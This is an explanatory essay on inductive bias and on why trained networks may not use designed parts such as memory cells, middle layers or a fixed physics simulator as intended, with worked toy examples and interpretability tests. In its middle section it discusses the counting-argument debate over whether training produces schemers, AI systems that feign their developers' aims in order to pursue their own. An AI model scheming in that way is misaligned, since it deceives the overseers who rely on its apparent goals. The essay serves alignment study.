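# Inductive bias and whether an optimizer uses a designed structure as intended

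## What does it mean for a learner to use a structure as intended?

Machine learning systems get their behavior from training on examples, but many designers also build in a part with a specific job, such as a memory to store facts, a planner to look ahead, modules for separate subtasks, or a layer of variables named after human concepts. Training then adjusts the whole system until its output scores well. The score doesn't measure whether the part does its intended job, so a system can score well while the part goes unused or does some other job.

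How much that matters depends on why the designer included the part. If the aim was only a better score, an idle memory wastes some computing but does no other harm. Often, though, the designer also wants to know what goes on inside the system. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, an essay on this problem, gives the example of a designer who could write a goal directly about diamonds after finding where an AI system represents them. If the designer is wrong about the location, the goal will be about something else.

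The learner is the system being trained. The optimizer is the process that searches for settings of the learner that score well. A designed structure is any part or restriction that the designer builds into the learner for a stated purpose.

### A network with four parameters

Suppose a learner receives two numbers, x₁ and then x₂, and must produce a third. By the time x₂ arrives x₁ has gone, so the designer adds a memory, m:

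m = a·x₁ + b

output = u·m + v·x₂

This arrangement of parts and connections is the network's architecture, and it stays fixed during training. The numbers a, b, u and v are its parameters, which training sets. Practical neural networks have the same ingredients but far more parameters, often billions, and they apply a curved function such as tanh between layers so that they can express more than weighted sums. The training objective measures how well the network does. Here it is the squared difference between the output and the right answer, which training should make small.

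Gradient descent is the usual optimizer. For each parameter, it computes a slope, which is how fast the error would rise if that parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Suppose an example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and right answer 2, and the parameters start at a = 1, b = 0, u = 0.5, v = 0.5. The output is 1, so the squared error is 1. The slopes are −2 for u and v and −1 for a and b. Subtracting one tenth of each slope from its parameter gives a = 1.1, b = 0.1, u = 0.7, v = 0.7. The output is then 1.54, and the squared error falls to 0.21. Training repeats this many times over many examples.

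Now suppose the training set contains three examples: (1, 1) with answer 2, (2, 2) with answer 4, and (3, 3) with answer 6. For the new input (1, 3), adding the numbers gives 4, doubling the second number gives 6, and doubling the first gives 2. All three rules fit the examples, and it is easy to construct another that also fits and gives 17. More varied examples would rule out some of these rules, but the same problem would remain for every input outside the training set. A learner whose only standard is agreement with the examples has no basis for choosing an answer for those inputs.

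Every learner that generalizes has some basis for choosing beyond its examples. Without one, it could only reproduce its training set. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell called this basis bias in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Gordon and desJardins, in a 1995 survey, quote the definition as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. The common name today is inductive bias.

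The small network gets its inductive bias from more than one place. Its architecture cannot multiply the inputs together, so any rule that involves (x₁ − x₂)² is out of reach. Its starting values matter too. If all four parameters start at zero, the slopes for a, b and u are zero and remain zero, so only v ever moves. Training ends at v = 2, which doubles the second number and leaves the memory out entirely. From the starting values in the worked step, training on the same three examples ends with both the memory and x₂ contributing. The examples and the objective were identical in the two runs. (An architecture excludes solutions altogether, while a starting point only favors some of them; the difference becomes important once a designer tries to enforce a use.)

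### Intended use, disuse and repurposing

The designer of this network meant m to carry x₁ forward until the network uses it to compute the output. If the task is addition, the setting a = 1, b = 0, u = 1, v = 1 does this. A trained learner uses a structure as intended when it computes with the structure what the designer meant it to compute.

Disuse is the case u = 0. Whatever the memory holds, the output hardly depends on it, and in this network it does not depend on it at all.

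Repurposing can occur if the task changes to "add 3 to the second number". The network's output line has no constant term, so the 3 must come from elsewhere, and setting a = 0, b = 3, u = 1, v = 1 supplies it through the memory. The memory now contains 3 whatever x₁ was, so the output depends heavily on the memory even though the memory holds no information about x₁.

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a similar failure in a real architecture. The paper introduced the LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, which takes in a sequence one element at a time and feeds its own previous state back into itself. To train a recurrent network, the optimizer sends the error signal backward through the steps, and each step multiplies the signal by a weight times the slope of the unit's activation function. For the logistic function, a common choice at the time, that slope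 never exceeds 0.25. With a weight of 2, the signal therefore shrinks by at least half at each step, and after twenty steps less than a millionth is left. In practice, the network cannot learn that something early in the sequence mattered.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's answer was the memory cell, a linear unit with a fixed connection of strength 1.0 to itself. The multiplying factor is then exactly 1, and the error signal survives for as many steps as necessary. In their notation, slightly simplified, the cell's contents s change by

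s(t) = s(t−1) + in(t)·g(t)

where g(t) is the incoming signal and in(t) is the input gate, a learned number between 0 and 1 that protects the contents from irrelevant inputs. A second learned number, the output gate, multiplies what leaves the cell and so protects the rest of the network from irrelevant contents. Each part had a stated purpose.

They did not expect training to produce those uses automatically. They wrote that early in training, a network can often reduce its error without storing anything over time, and will then "tend to abuse memory cells, e.g., as bias cells". The cell's activation becomes a constant, like the 3 in the small network, and its outgoing connections serve as adjustable thresholds for other units. This causes trouble later, when reducing the remaining error does require memory but the cells are already being used for something else, and freeing them may take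 a long time. They also counted it as abuse when two cells store the same information, because one is redundant even though both store something, as intended.

One of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's remedies was to withhold the memory cell until the network needed it. In one experiment, the training set had two sequences, identical except that one began and ended with x and the other with y. The network had to predict each next symbol. With a gap of 100 steps, 99 of the 100 predictions follow from the current symbol alone, and only the last requires memory. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber added the cell and its input gate once the error had stopped falling, when the remaining error was the kind that memory can reduce. The LSTM solved the task in every trial, after 5,040 sequences on average, while two standard methods for training ordinary recurrent networks never solved it. This is good evidence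 for the LSTM but weaker evidence for the remedy, because the LSTM was compared with other methods and not with an LSTM that had its cell from the start.

The other remedy was to start the output gates mostly closed. In an experiment on an artificial grammar, they gave the gates initial biases of −1, −2 and −3, which left them about 27, 12 and 5 percent open. A cell behind such a gate contributes little at first, and a more negative bias delays its use for longer. Both remedies work by changing the timing, and neither rules out the constant-valued solution.

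### What the GRU suggests about the LSTM

If training can put a part to unplanned use, the designer's account of why the whole system works may also be wrong. A later design offers a partial check. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a simpler unit, since known as the gated recurrent unit or GRU. It has two gates, against a memory cell and four gating units in the LSTM by their count. Its new state is a weighted average of the old state and a candidate:

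h(t) = z·h(t−1) + (1−z)·candidate

*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* suggests that LSTMs may not work for the reasons their inventors had in mind, since the GRU dropped about half of the LSTM's machinery and seems to work about as well.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) compared the LSTM and the GRU with a plain tanh unit in networks of matched size. The three performed similarly on music, but both gated units did much better on two sets of raw speech recordings. Test losses, where lower is better, were 2.70 (LSTM), 3.59 (GRU) and 6.44 (tanh) on one set and 1.26, 0.88 and 7.62 on the other. Chung and colleagues did not conclude that either gated unit was better than the other. They noted that both add new content to the old state, whereas the plain unit overwrites it, and that the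 addition gives the error signal a short path back through time. This was Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's central idea for the LSTM. The GRU's success therefore supports their main reason for the design but counts against the need for a separate cell and an output gate.

Their account is less well supported on another point. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, changed one component of the standard LSTM at a time, across 5,400 training runs on speech, handwriting and music, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function were the most critical. The 1997 design had no forget gate. Later researchers added it so that a cell could reset itself. It multiplies the cell's old contents by a learned number between 0 and 1, instead of the fixed 1.0 that the original design treated as central.

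The GRU does not match the LSTM on every task. The LSTM's separate cell seems unnecessary on music, but it helps with counting. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, trained small networks to recognize strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n up to 100. The LSTM stayed accurate up to n = 256. The GRU began accepting strings with one extra b at n = 39, well inside its training range. The results differ because a GRU's state is an average that its equations keep between −1 and 1, while an LSTM cell can keep adding and so can count.

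### Names and tests

Words like "memory" and "forget" make it harder to see whether a learner uses a structure as intended. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics", program parts named after what the programmer hopes they do. In a passage quoted in Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he says that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed without evidence that the program understands, and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone still believes that it implements some part of understanding. Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* quotes a companion example, in which the statement that happiness is a state of mind becomes IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073) and looks much less appealing.

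McDermott was writing about programs in which a person had written every line. In a learner, the designer names a part before the optimizer determines what it does, so the name is a guess about what the part will do. If we rename the forget gate G0034, we can still describe it as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the previous state, and this description holds for every trained LSTM. Whether the number has anything to do with forgetting has to be tested in each trained network.

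Researchers can check whether a part contains certain information by training a probe, a small separate model that predicts some quantity, such as x₁, from the values inside the part. If the probe succeeds, the information is readable there, but the learner may not use it. Testing whether the learner uses it requires an intervention, which changes an internal value and observes the effect on the output. Ablation removes a part or replaces its value with a constant such as zero. Patching replaces a part's value during one run with the value the same part had on a different input.

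The four-parameter network shows why the choice of test matters. The table gives the results for the input (1, 3). Ablation sets m to zero, and patching replaces m with its value for the input (5, 3).

| Setting | Can a probe read x₁ from m? | Output after ablation | Output after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use (a=1, b=0, u=1, v=1) | Yes | 4 becomes 3 | 4 becomes 8 |
| Disuse (a=1, b=0, u=0, v=2) | Yes | stays at 6 | stays at 6 |
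| Repurposing (a=0, b=3, u=1, v=1) | No | 6 becomes 3 | stays at 6 |

Probing does not distinguish intended use from disuse, since x₁ is in the memory in both cases. Ablation reveals disuse but not repurposing, since the output still depends on m when the memory is repurposed. Only patching identifies the memory that carries x₁ to the output, because patching that memory changes the output by 4, exactly the difference between the two first numbers. Results in a large network are rarely this clear, and setting a value to zero can disrupt a network simply because that value was never zero in training.

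Indirect evidence can also help. Weiss and colleagues plotted the values of their LSTM's cells and found that some increased with each a and decreased with each b. The plots alone don't show that the network's output depended on those cells. But the trained counters were slightly inexact, and on long strings the network began to reject equal numbers of a's and b's and to accept one extra b. A drifting counter would produce this mistake if the output depended on it.

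A common variant of ablation, which answers a different question, is to train the model without the component. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, split the LSTM into its gated memory and the simple recurrent network that feeds it, then trained versions that lacked one or the other. On a standard test of predicting English text, the full LSTM had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 83.9, compared with 80.5 without the inner recurrent network and 140.9 without the gates and memory. Results were similar for English-to-German translation, where the full LSTM scored 38.2, the version without the inner network 37.8 and the version without the gates 26.5 (higher is better). The settings had been tuned for the full LSTM, which makes the result more convincing. On these tasks, the results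 seem to contradict the common assumption that the inner network does the modeling and the gates merely help it train.

Levy and colleagues trained each reduced network from scratch, so they showed only that an LSTM can work without its inner recurrent network. A full LSTM might still rely on that network because it was there during training. Testing this requires removing the inner network from a trained LSTM without retraining the rest.

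## Why would an optimizer not use a structure as its designer meant it?

*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, which was online by October 2025, argues that designers should expect failures like the constant in the memory cell in general, though that one case could be a quirk of its architecture. According to the essay, an optimizer building a model of the world will by default use a structure differently from how its designer intended, because other uses are easier. In the main example, a thought experiment the essay credits to Vivek Hebbar, the designer writes the laws of physics into the learner, where the optimizer cannot change them.

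### A computer inside the simulated world

The example starts from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. The method considers every possible program for a Turing machine, an abstract device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. Each program starts with a weight that halves for every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. After each observation, the method discards every program that predicted something else and uses a weighted vote of the rest to predict the next observation. No real computer could run this method, because the list of programs never ends and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever produce an answer. Theorists use it as a model of a perfect learner.

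Suppose the observations are camera images, and the search finds a program that predicts them all. The program contains whatever information about the world it needs for those predictions, but in a format that nobody chose. A designer who wants to find how it represents diamonds has to reverse-engineer the program first.

To avoid this, the designer splits the program up and fixes the part that moves the world forward in time:

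state(t+1) = QC(state(t))

prediction(t) = B(state(t))

QC is a quantum chemistry simulator that the designer wrote from known physics. B is the bridging laws, which turn a state of the simulated world into the picture the camera would take, and it is the same at every step. The search chooses only B and the initial state. The system receives no observations while it runs, so the initial state has to contain all the information needed for the predictions.

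In the designer's intended solution, the initial state is the real arrangement of matter when the camera was switched on, and B describes light falling on the sensor. The designer knows how QC stores a carbon atom, so they can search the state for carbon atoms in a diamond lattice. The essay acknowledges that simulating at least a whole planet this way would take an absurd amount of computing, but sets that problem aside.

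The trouble is that matter can form computers. A simulator that handles real chemistry also handles silicon and copper, and so it handles circuits. QC is Turing-complete, meaning that with a suitable initial state it can carry out any computation at all, up to the limits of the simulated space. That makes the following solution available to the search:

1. The initial state arranges simulated atoms into a computer with a program in its memory.
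2. QC moves the atoms forward in time, which runs the computer, just as real physics runs a real one.
3. The program works out the camera's next picture by its own method.
4. B reads the answer off the computer's memory.

QC still computes chemistry correctly here, but it computes the chemistry of the machine. The model of the outside world is in the machine's memory, in a format that nobody chose. A search of the state for diamonds would therefore find only diamonds that are physically part of the machine. The designer still has the original problem, now with an extra layer to interpret.

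This solution can also be more accurate than the intended one. QC contains approximation errors and leaves out gravity, so under the intended use a dropped ball would not fall. The inner program can use a better approximation of quantum field theory, the deeper theory of particles, and can devote its computation to the details that matter for the picture. According to the essay, this solution should also be more efficient. That is less obvious, because QC has to simulate every atom of the inner computer, so each of the inner computer's calculations takes an enormous amount of computation. The solution saves computation only if the inner computer is much smaller than the Earth, which seems plausible when the task is to predict one camera. A preference for short descriptions, like Solomonoff's, would also favor this solution, because specifying the positions of the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms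 takes far more bits than specifying the layout of a computer and a program.

Even if a designer found a constraint that ruled out computers in the initial state, the essay predicts that the search would find another unintended solution, because the combinations of initial state and bridging laws that use QC as intended seem few compared with those that don't.

### Four claims in one argument

The argument combines four claims, and they support conclusions of very different strength.

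The most certain reason is that the objective does not depend on what the designer meant the structure to represent. In the physics example, training compares a predicted picture with a recorded one, and that comparison does not involve atoms. Training therefore will not correct an unintended use that scores as well as the intended one. An unintended use is not necessarily likely, though, because even when two solutions score equally well, training can reliably end at the one the designer wanted, whether because of the starting values or for some other reason.

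Expressive power, the range of functions that a structure can compute, determines whether unintended uses are possible. The essay makes a strong version of this claim: "above some threshold of expressive power anything can be abused". This alone shows only that abuse is possible, not that it will happen. It is also the most useful claim for a designer, who can rule out an unintended use by choosing a structure that cannot express it.

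Another argument is that unintended uses outnumber intended ones. This would make an unintended use likely if the optimizer drew a solution at random, with equal chances for each. Most of the dispute is about whether training resembles such a draw.

Finally, unintended uses often need fewer resources or are more accurate. When this is true, the objective favors them, and better training makes the problem worse. But it has to be shown case by case. In the physics example, whether it is true depends on the errors in QC. If the simulator were perfect, at least the part of the argument based on accuracy would no longer apply.

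So the words "by default" in the essay's conclusion depend on the last two claims. Without those claims, we can conclude only that an optimizer *could* misuse a structure and that the objective would not prevent it.

### Two numbers that multiply to six

A much smaller example isolates the claim that the objective does not register meaning. A warehouse stores apples in boxes, with 2 bags in each box and 3 apples in each bag. A learner receives the number of boxes, x, and must output the number of apples, 6x. The designer also wants to read off the number of bags along the way and so adds a middle value, h:

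h = a·x

output = b·h

The designer means a = 2 and b = 3. But the output is a·b·x, so the squared error is

(a·b − 6)²·x²

and this is zero for every pair with a·b = 6. The table shows some of these pairs at work on 10 boxes.

| a | b | h | Output | What h holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 20 | 60 | bags, as intended |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 60 | boxes |
| 6 | 1 | 60 | 60 | apples |
| −2 | −3 | −20 | 60 | bags with the wrong sign |
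| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | 60 | nothing with a name |

Gradient descent stops at any of these pairs, because all the slopes are zero wherever the error is zero. More data would not distinguish them, because they give the same output for every possible x. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard testing cannot give enough assurance of safety, because two networks can do equally well on the training set but compute their outputs in essentially different ways and so generalize differently. A good enough test might include an input on which those two networks' outputs differ, but the apple networks' outputs never differ, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at h.

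With a wider structure there is more freedom. Let a first layer, the matrix A, turn the input into a list of numbers h, and let a second layer, the matrix B, turn h into the output. (This B has nothing to do with the bridging laws.) Take any invertible matrix M, which is a matrix whose effect another matrix, M⁻¹, exactly undoes. Then

(B·M⁻¹)·(M·A) = B·A

so a network with layers M·A and B·M⁻¹ gives the same output as the original for every input, while its middle layer holds M·h instead of h.

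Suppose h is meant to hold the number of apples and the number of pears in an order, say 4 and 3, and the output is the total price, at 1 per apple and 2 per pear. The intended second layer has weights 1 and 2 and gives 10. Now let M replace the two counts with their sum and their difference, 7 and 1. A second layer with weights 1.5 and −0.5 also gives 10.5 − 0.5 = 10. But a designer who reads the first number as the apple count will get 7 instead of 4, and setting the second number to zero to remove the pears will give a price of 10.5 instead of 4.

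If h has n numbers, M has n² entries, so a middle layer of 1,000 numbers has a million-dimensional family of equivalent networks. This holds exactly only when there is no nonlinear function between the two layers. If the network applies tanh to each number in h, mixing apples with pears generally changes the output, and only reordering the numbers or flipping their signs leaves it unchanged. The designer still cannot know in advance which position holds the apples, but the ambiguity is far smaller.

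Large networks do contain pairs of layers with nothing nonlinear between them. In the basic transformer, the design behind most language models, the attention mechanism compares a "query" vector with a "key" vector, and the result depends only on the product of the two matrices that produce them. Someone could insert M there without changing any output, yet nobody regards this as misuse. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* notes that the names suggest a vague meaning, but designers have no real expectation of how training will use the vectors. Researchers were surprised to find that networks trained on clock arithmetic added numbers using waves of different frequencies, but nobody had intended the networks to use another method. *Dreams of AI alignment*, an essay on misleading names in AI, treats such names as a more serious problem and lists "attention mechanism" among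 its examples.

The damage from the inserted matrix depends on what the designer wants from the layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes criteria that build on linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of internal values. Roughly, the criteria require the network's computation to pass through a representation of the process that generated the data. A linear probe can easily recover the number of apples from the scrambled layer by adding half of 7 to half of 1, so the layer still represents apples and pears, though not where the designer expected them. The computer inside the simulated world is a much worse case, because a weighted sum of atom positions is very unlikely to give the number of diamonds that a program in the computer's memory tracks.

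### Counting solutions

The apple example has one intended pair of numbers and infinitely many unintended ones, but that doesn't mean the intended pair has no chance. The small number of intended solutions that the essay remarks on doesn't show this for physics either.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack this kind of inference. They respond to the argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI system that pretends to share its developers' aims so that it can pursue its own later, because a great many goals could lead a system to scheme and only a few would not. They reply with a parody. Far more functions fit the training examples and fail everywhere else than fit them and also get new examples right, so by the same reasoning, training should almost always produce a network that has merely memorized.

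One example is adding two numbers of up to four digits, which gives 100 million possible questions and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of the questions, about 10 to the power of 430,096,561 functions answer all of those correctly. The share of those functions that also get more than half of the test questions right is too small for standard mathematical software to compute, yet trained networks do learn to add.

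Networks can express functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, as shown by an experiment that Belrose and Pope cite. Tom Goldstein and colleagues added a term to the objective that rewarded wrong answers on a set of held-out examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect accuracy in training but less than 53 percent on the test set, where guessing gives 50. Ordinary training reached 98.5 percent. Many of the bad networks had parameter values close to those of the good one, so training passed near them without ending there. Belrose and Pope add that wider networks, which can express more functions, usually generalize better than narrow ones, which counts against any simple rule that more expressive power brings more misuse.

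They say both arguments rely on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when there is no reason to favor any. The principle gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a 2026 essay, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if "random" means two random endpoints, 1/2 if it means a random midpoint along a random radius, and 1/4 if it means a random midpoint anywhere inside the circle.

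The apple network has the same problem. Among its solutions with a between 1 and 6, we can call those with a between 1.5 and 2.5 nearly right. If every value of a from 1 to 6 is equally likely, 20 percent of the solutions are nearly right. If every value of b from 1 to 6 is equally likely instead, the figure is 32 percent, because the same nearly right solutions have b between 2.4 and 4. Nothing about the network makes either figure correct.

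Training does not draw from these solutions at random. If gradient descent starts at a = 1 and b = 1, the two numbers receive equal changes and stay equal, because the slope for a is proportional to b and the slope for b is proportional to a, with the same factor in both. If the steps are small enough to converge, both always end at the square root of 6, about 2.45, however many other solutions there are. Belrose and Pope are right that the number of solutions does not predict this. But h then holds about 2.45 times the number of boxes, which is still not what the designer meant.

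### Replies to the counting objection

In the discussion under Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and others replied that a careful counting argument never predicted memorization. In their view, one should count the settings of the learner that produce each function, rather than the functions themselves. Imagine a learner with 100 bits of memory. A simple rule takes up 20 bits and leaves 80 that can hold anything, so 2⁸⁰ settings follow the rule. A table of memorized examples takes up 60 bits and leaves 40 to determine its answers on other inputs, so there are 2⁴⁰ such settings. The rule has about a trillion times as many settings as the tables, although the tables can represent far more functions. Counted this way, simple solutions take up most of the space of settings, so the success of ordinary training is not surprising.

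This rescues the counting argument but changes its claim. Unintended uses must now have more weight than the intended one under the optimizer's inductive bias, rather than just be more numerous. For the physics simulator, that seems likely if the bias favors short descriptions. For the apples, a = 2 is not obviously simpler or more complicated than a = 1. It is also unclear how far this applies to real training. Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticizing, complains that discussions of simplicity are often vague about what the word means and in what sense gradient descent selects for it. Hubinger's version measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to write an algorithm down, and nobody has shown that gradient descent ranks networks by that length.

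Someone could also reply that the exact weighting hardly matters, because the intended solution would be rare under almost any weighting that did not have the answer built in. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers a commenter who argued this way about AI goals with a comparison to biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a vanishing fraction would produce one with legs. Evolution still produced legs, because they were useful under the conditions of selection. The reply accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how training really works. This seems right for designed structures too. If only a small share of the possible solutions use a structure as intended, that is a reason not to take the intended use for granted, but it doesn't tell us how probable that use is.

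The success of deep learning can also prove only so much here. The parody about memorization concerns outputs, which training corrects. One participant in the debate pointed to a 2023 experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which an agent in a video game learned to run to the right because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin to random places in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent go for the coin. This worked because running right and seeking the coin lead to different scores once the coin moves. But every pair with a·b = 6 generalizes perfectly, and training favors the computer inside the simulator because it predicts well, so good performance on new inputs is no evidence against either kind of misuse.

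Belrose and Pope would probably not be troubled by this. They discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor: where nearly all small black dots are flies, a frog that snaps at dots catches as many flies as one that snaps at flies, so natural selection cannot favor either. Following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, they answer that there is no precise fact about what the frog is aiming at, and that in practice it matters only whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. This is reasonable for someone who wants only good behavior. But a designer who built h to count bags also wants h to count them, and for that purpose the difference between 20 and 10 is precise.

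Their essay even lends some support to the claim that unintended uses require fewer resources. They argue that training will not produce a separate, swappable "goal slot" inside a network, and they quote the researcher Beren Millidge on the disadvantages of such a separation. The system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for the task at hand. The clean, general-purpose part that a designer wants has the same disadvantages, and an objective that measures only the current task does not reward the learner for accepting them. Someone who rejects counting arguments altogether can therefore still expect an optimizer to use a structure in unintended ways.

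### What an ideal search finds and what gradient descent finds

In the apple network, nothing stands between a and b, so each can undo any change to the other. In the physics example, QC stands between the initial state and the bridging laws, so fixing the physics excludes many simple ways to scramble the state. If the search stored every atom's position at double its true value, for example, QC would compute the wrong forces, and the bridging laws could not easily repair the result. Turing completeness gets around this restriction, because a simulator that can run any program can also run one that ignores the designer's way of storing the world.

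Many systems are Turing-complete without looking like computers. In Conway's Game of Life, each square of a grid turns on or off according to how many of its neighbors are on, and enthusiasts have built working computers out of such squares. The essay singles out Turing-complete structures as the most dangerous because a designer thinking about the intended meaning could easily overlook that they can contain a computer. But an optimizer can also misuse a structure that isn't Turing-complete, such as two multiplied numbers, and it won't necessarily misuse one that is. Turing completeness establishes that some initial state contains the computer, not that the optimizer will find it. Similarly, Goldstein's experiment established that some networks fit the training data and fail the test, but ordinary training did not end at those networks.

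Whether training would reach the computer depends on the kind of search. Solomonoff induction considers every candidate, however strange, and keeps those that fit the data, while gradient descent only improves a single candidate in small steps. A partly built computer predicts nothing, so no series of small improvements leads from a random cloud of atoms to a working machine. Gradients would also be a poor guide, because a tiny change in where one atom starts soon changes where all the others go. For the same reasons, gradient descent would have no better chance of finding the intended solution, the true positions of the Earth's atoms. With current methods, this experiment would most likely find nothing useful.

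Neural networks also differ from Solomonoff induction in how they limit running time. Solomonoff's weights depend only on a program's length, so a very slow program gets the same weight as a fast one of equal length. A typical neural network has a fixed number of layers and performs a fixed amount of computation for each output, which leaves little room to simulate one machine inside another. Belrose and Pope object more broadly to arguments from Solomonoff induction, because it is provably impossible to carry out and, in their view, neural networks look nothing like it. The physics example is therefore better evidence about what an extremely thorough search would do than about current training. Gradient descent has been shown to find simpler kinds of misuse, such as a memory cell that holds a constant or a middle value that is 2.45 times the number of boxes.

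In *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics*, the author is still "pretty sure" that learning structures with meaning is possible, and thinks a safe superintelligence probably requires it, but expects it to take much more work than defining a structure and assigning meanings to its parts. The essay's one suggestion is to restrict what the learner can express, as convolutional networks do by processing every part of an image in the same way. A reply to the essay proposes leaving the learner unrestricted and looking for concepts in the information that many different well-fitting models share. In the apple example, it would be enough to fix b at 3, or to count the bags in a few boxes and train h to match.

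## How does inductive bias decide which use the optimizer finds?

Either fixing b at 3 or training h on counted bags would give the apple network its intended middle value. Fixing b removes every other solution, while counting bags adds data that the other solutions don't fit. Without either change, inductive bias determines which solution the optimizer finds.

*The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* describes convolutional networks as having "a sort of extreme inductive bias" and suggests some link between such biases and intended use, but adds "I don't fully grasp it". When two uses fit the data equally well, the bias decides between them, and a designed structure helps only if it moves the bias toward the intended use. The link is more complicated when one use fits better than another, or when training settles before it reaches the best-fitting one.

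A structure can change the bias by excluding solutions, by making some solutions more probable, or by making some faster to learn. Excluding solutions is a hard constraint, like b = 3. The other two are soft preferences, because every solution remains available. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's nearly closed output gates, for example, are a soft preference about learning speed. Soft preferences can also come from the training objective. A common one is weight decay, a small penalty on the sum of the squared parameters. In the apple network that sum is 13 for the intended pair (2, 3), 37 for (1, 6) and 12 for two numbers of about 2.45, so weight decay slightly favors the last pair over the intended one. A penalty on (b − 3)² would favor the intended pair instead.

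### Odds between two uses

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, makes the idea of a preference exact:

P(use | data) ∝ P(use) × P(data | use)

The first factor on the right is the prior, the probability of a use before any data, and it represents the inductive bias. The second is the fit, the probability that the use gives to the data. Dividing this formula for one use by the same formula for another gives the odds between them:

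odds after the data = odds before the data × ratio of the fits

If two uses predict the training outputs equally well, their likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds between them stay the same no matter how large the training set is.

Suppose a solution that takes n bits to describe has a prior of 2⁻ⁿ, as in Solomonoff induction. If the intended use takes 120 bits and a repurposing takes 100, the odds favor the repurposing by 2²⁰ to 1, about a million to one. Now suppose the designer collects yes-or-no labels on the intermediate value, such as whether a given order fills more than 15 bags. The intended use matches every label, while the repurposing matches each one only half the time and so has a 1 in 2³⁰ chance of matching 30 in a row. If the trained structure matches all 30, the odds become 2¹⁰ to 1, about a thousand to one, in favor of the intended use.

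The first 20 of those labels only cancel the prior. A repurposing closer to the designer's meaning takes more labels to rule out. If it matches 90 percent of the labels, the designer needs 132 just to make the odds even.

The description length of each use depends on the language it is written in, and a designed structure changes that language. Suppose the intended use needs 120 bits and the repurposing needs 100, and a built-in part supplies 30 of the bits for the intended use and none for the repurposing. The intended use then needs 90 more bits, so the odds are 2¹⁰ to 1 in its favor before anyone collects a label. But a part so general that it shortens both descriptions equally leaves the odds unchanged, and a Turing-complete simulator may well be such a part.

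A hard constraint corresponds to giving the excluded solution a prior of zero, so its posterior is also zero however well it fits the data. The designer can therefore be certain that this solution will not appear. But if the constraint excludes the intended use by mistake, no amount of data will let the optimizer find it.

### When the simpler use fits slightly worse

A repurposing can also be simpler than the intended use but a little less accurate. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues analyze this kind of competition with singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings can express the same function. For a simple solution and a more accurate but more complex one, after n training examples, the theory gives roughly

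log odds for the simple solution = (complexity gap) × log n − (loss gap) × n

Loss is the average error per example. The measure of complexity is the "local learning coefficient", which is lower when a solution sits in a broad region of parameter settings that do almost as well. Because n grows faster than log n, the accurate solution wins eventually, but that can take a while. With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, the simple solution stays ahead until about 9,100 examples. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, so this is only a rough figure.)

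Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that, for this reason, an AI system trained to follow complicated human values could learn a simplification of the behavior its developers want, even if the training data single out exactly that behavior. The same reasoning applies to a designed structure whose intended use is only slightly more accurate than a simpler alternative.

The theory describes Bayesian inference, and they acknowledge that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the most probable parameters. As evidence that the two can behave alike, they cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that learn linear regression from examples in their input. During training, the transformers first approached a solution that generalizes, then settled on one that memorizes and has higher estimated complexity. The simpler solution was arguably also the better one, so a bias toward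 simplicity need not work against the designer.

For the apple network, the coefficient is the same at every pair with a·b = 6, so the leading terms cancel and the theory doesn't determine the choice between pairs. That choice depends on the prior in Bayesian inference and on the starting values in gradient descent.

### Finding the right factors without labels

Labels on the intermediate value made the optimizer likely to find the intended use. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) examined what a learner can do without labels. A disentangled representation is a code in which each number stands for one factor that varies in the data, such as an object's position, size or color. Many researchers had hoped that a learner could find such a code from images alone.

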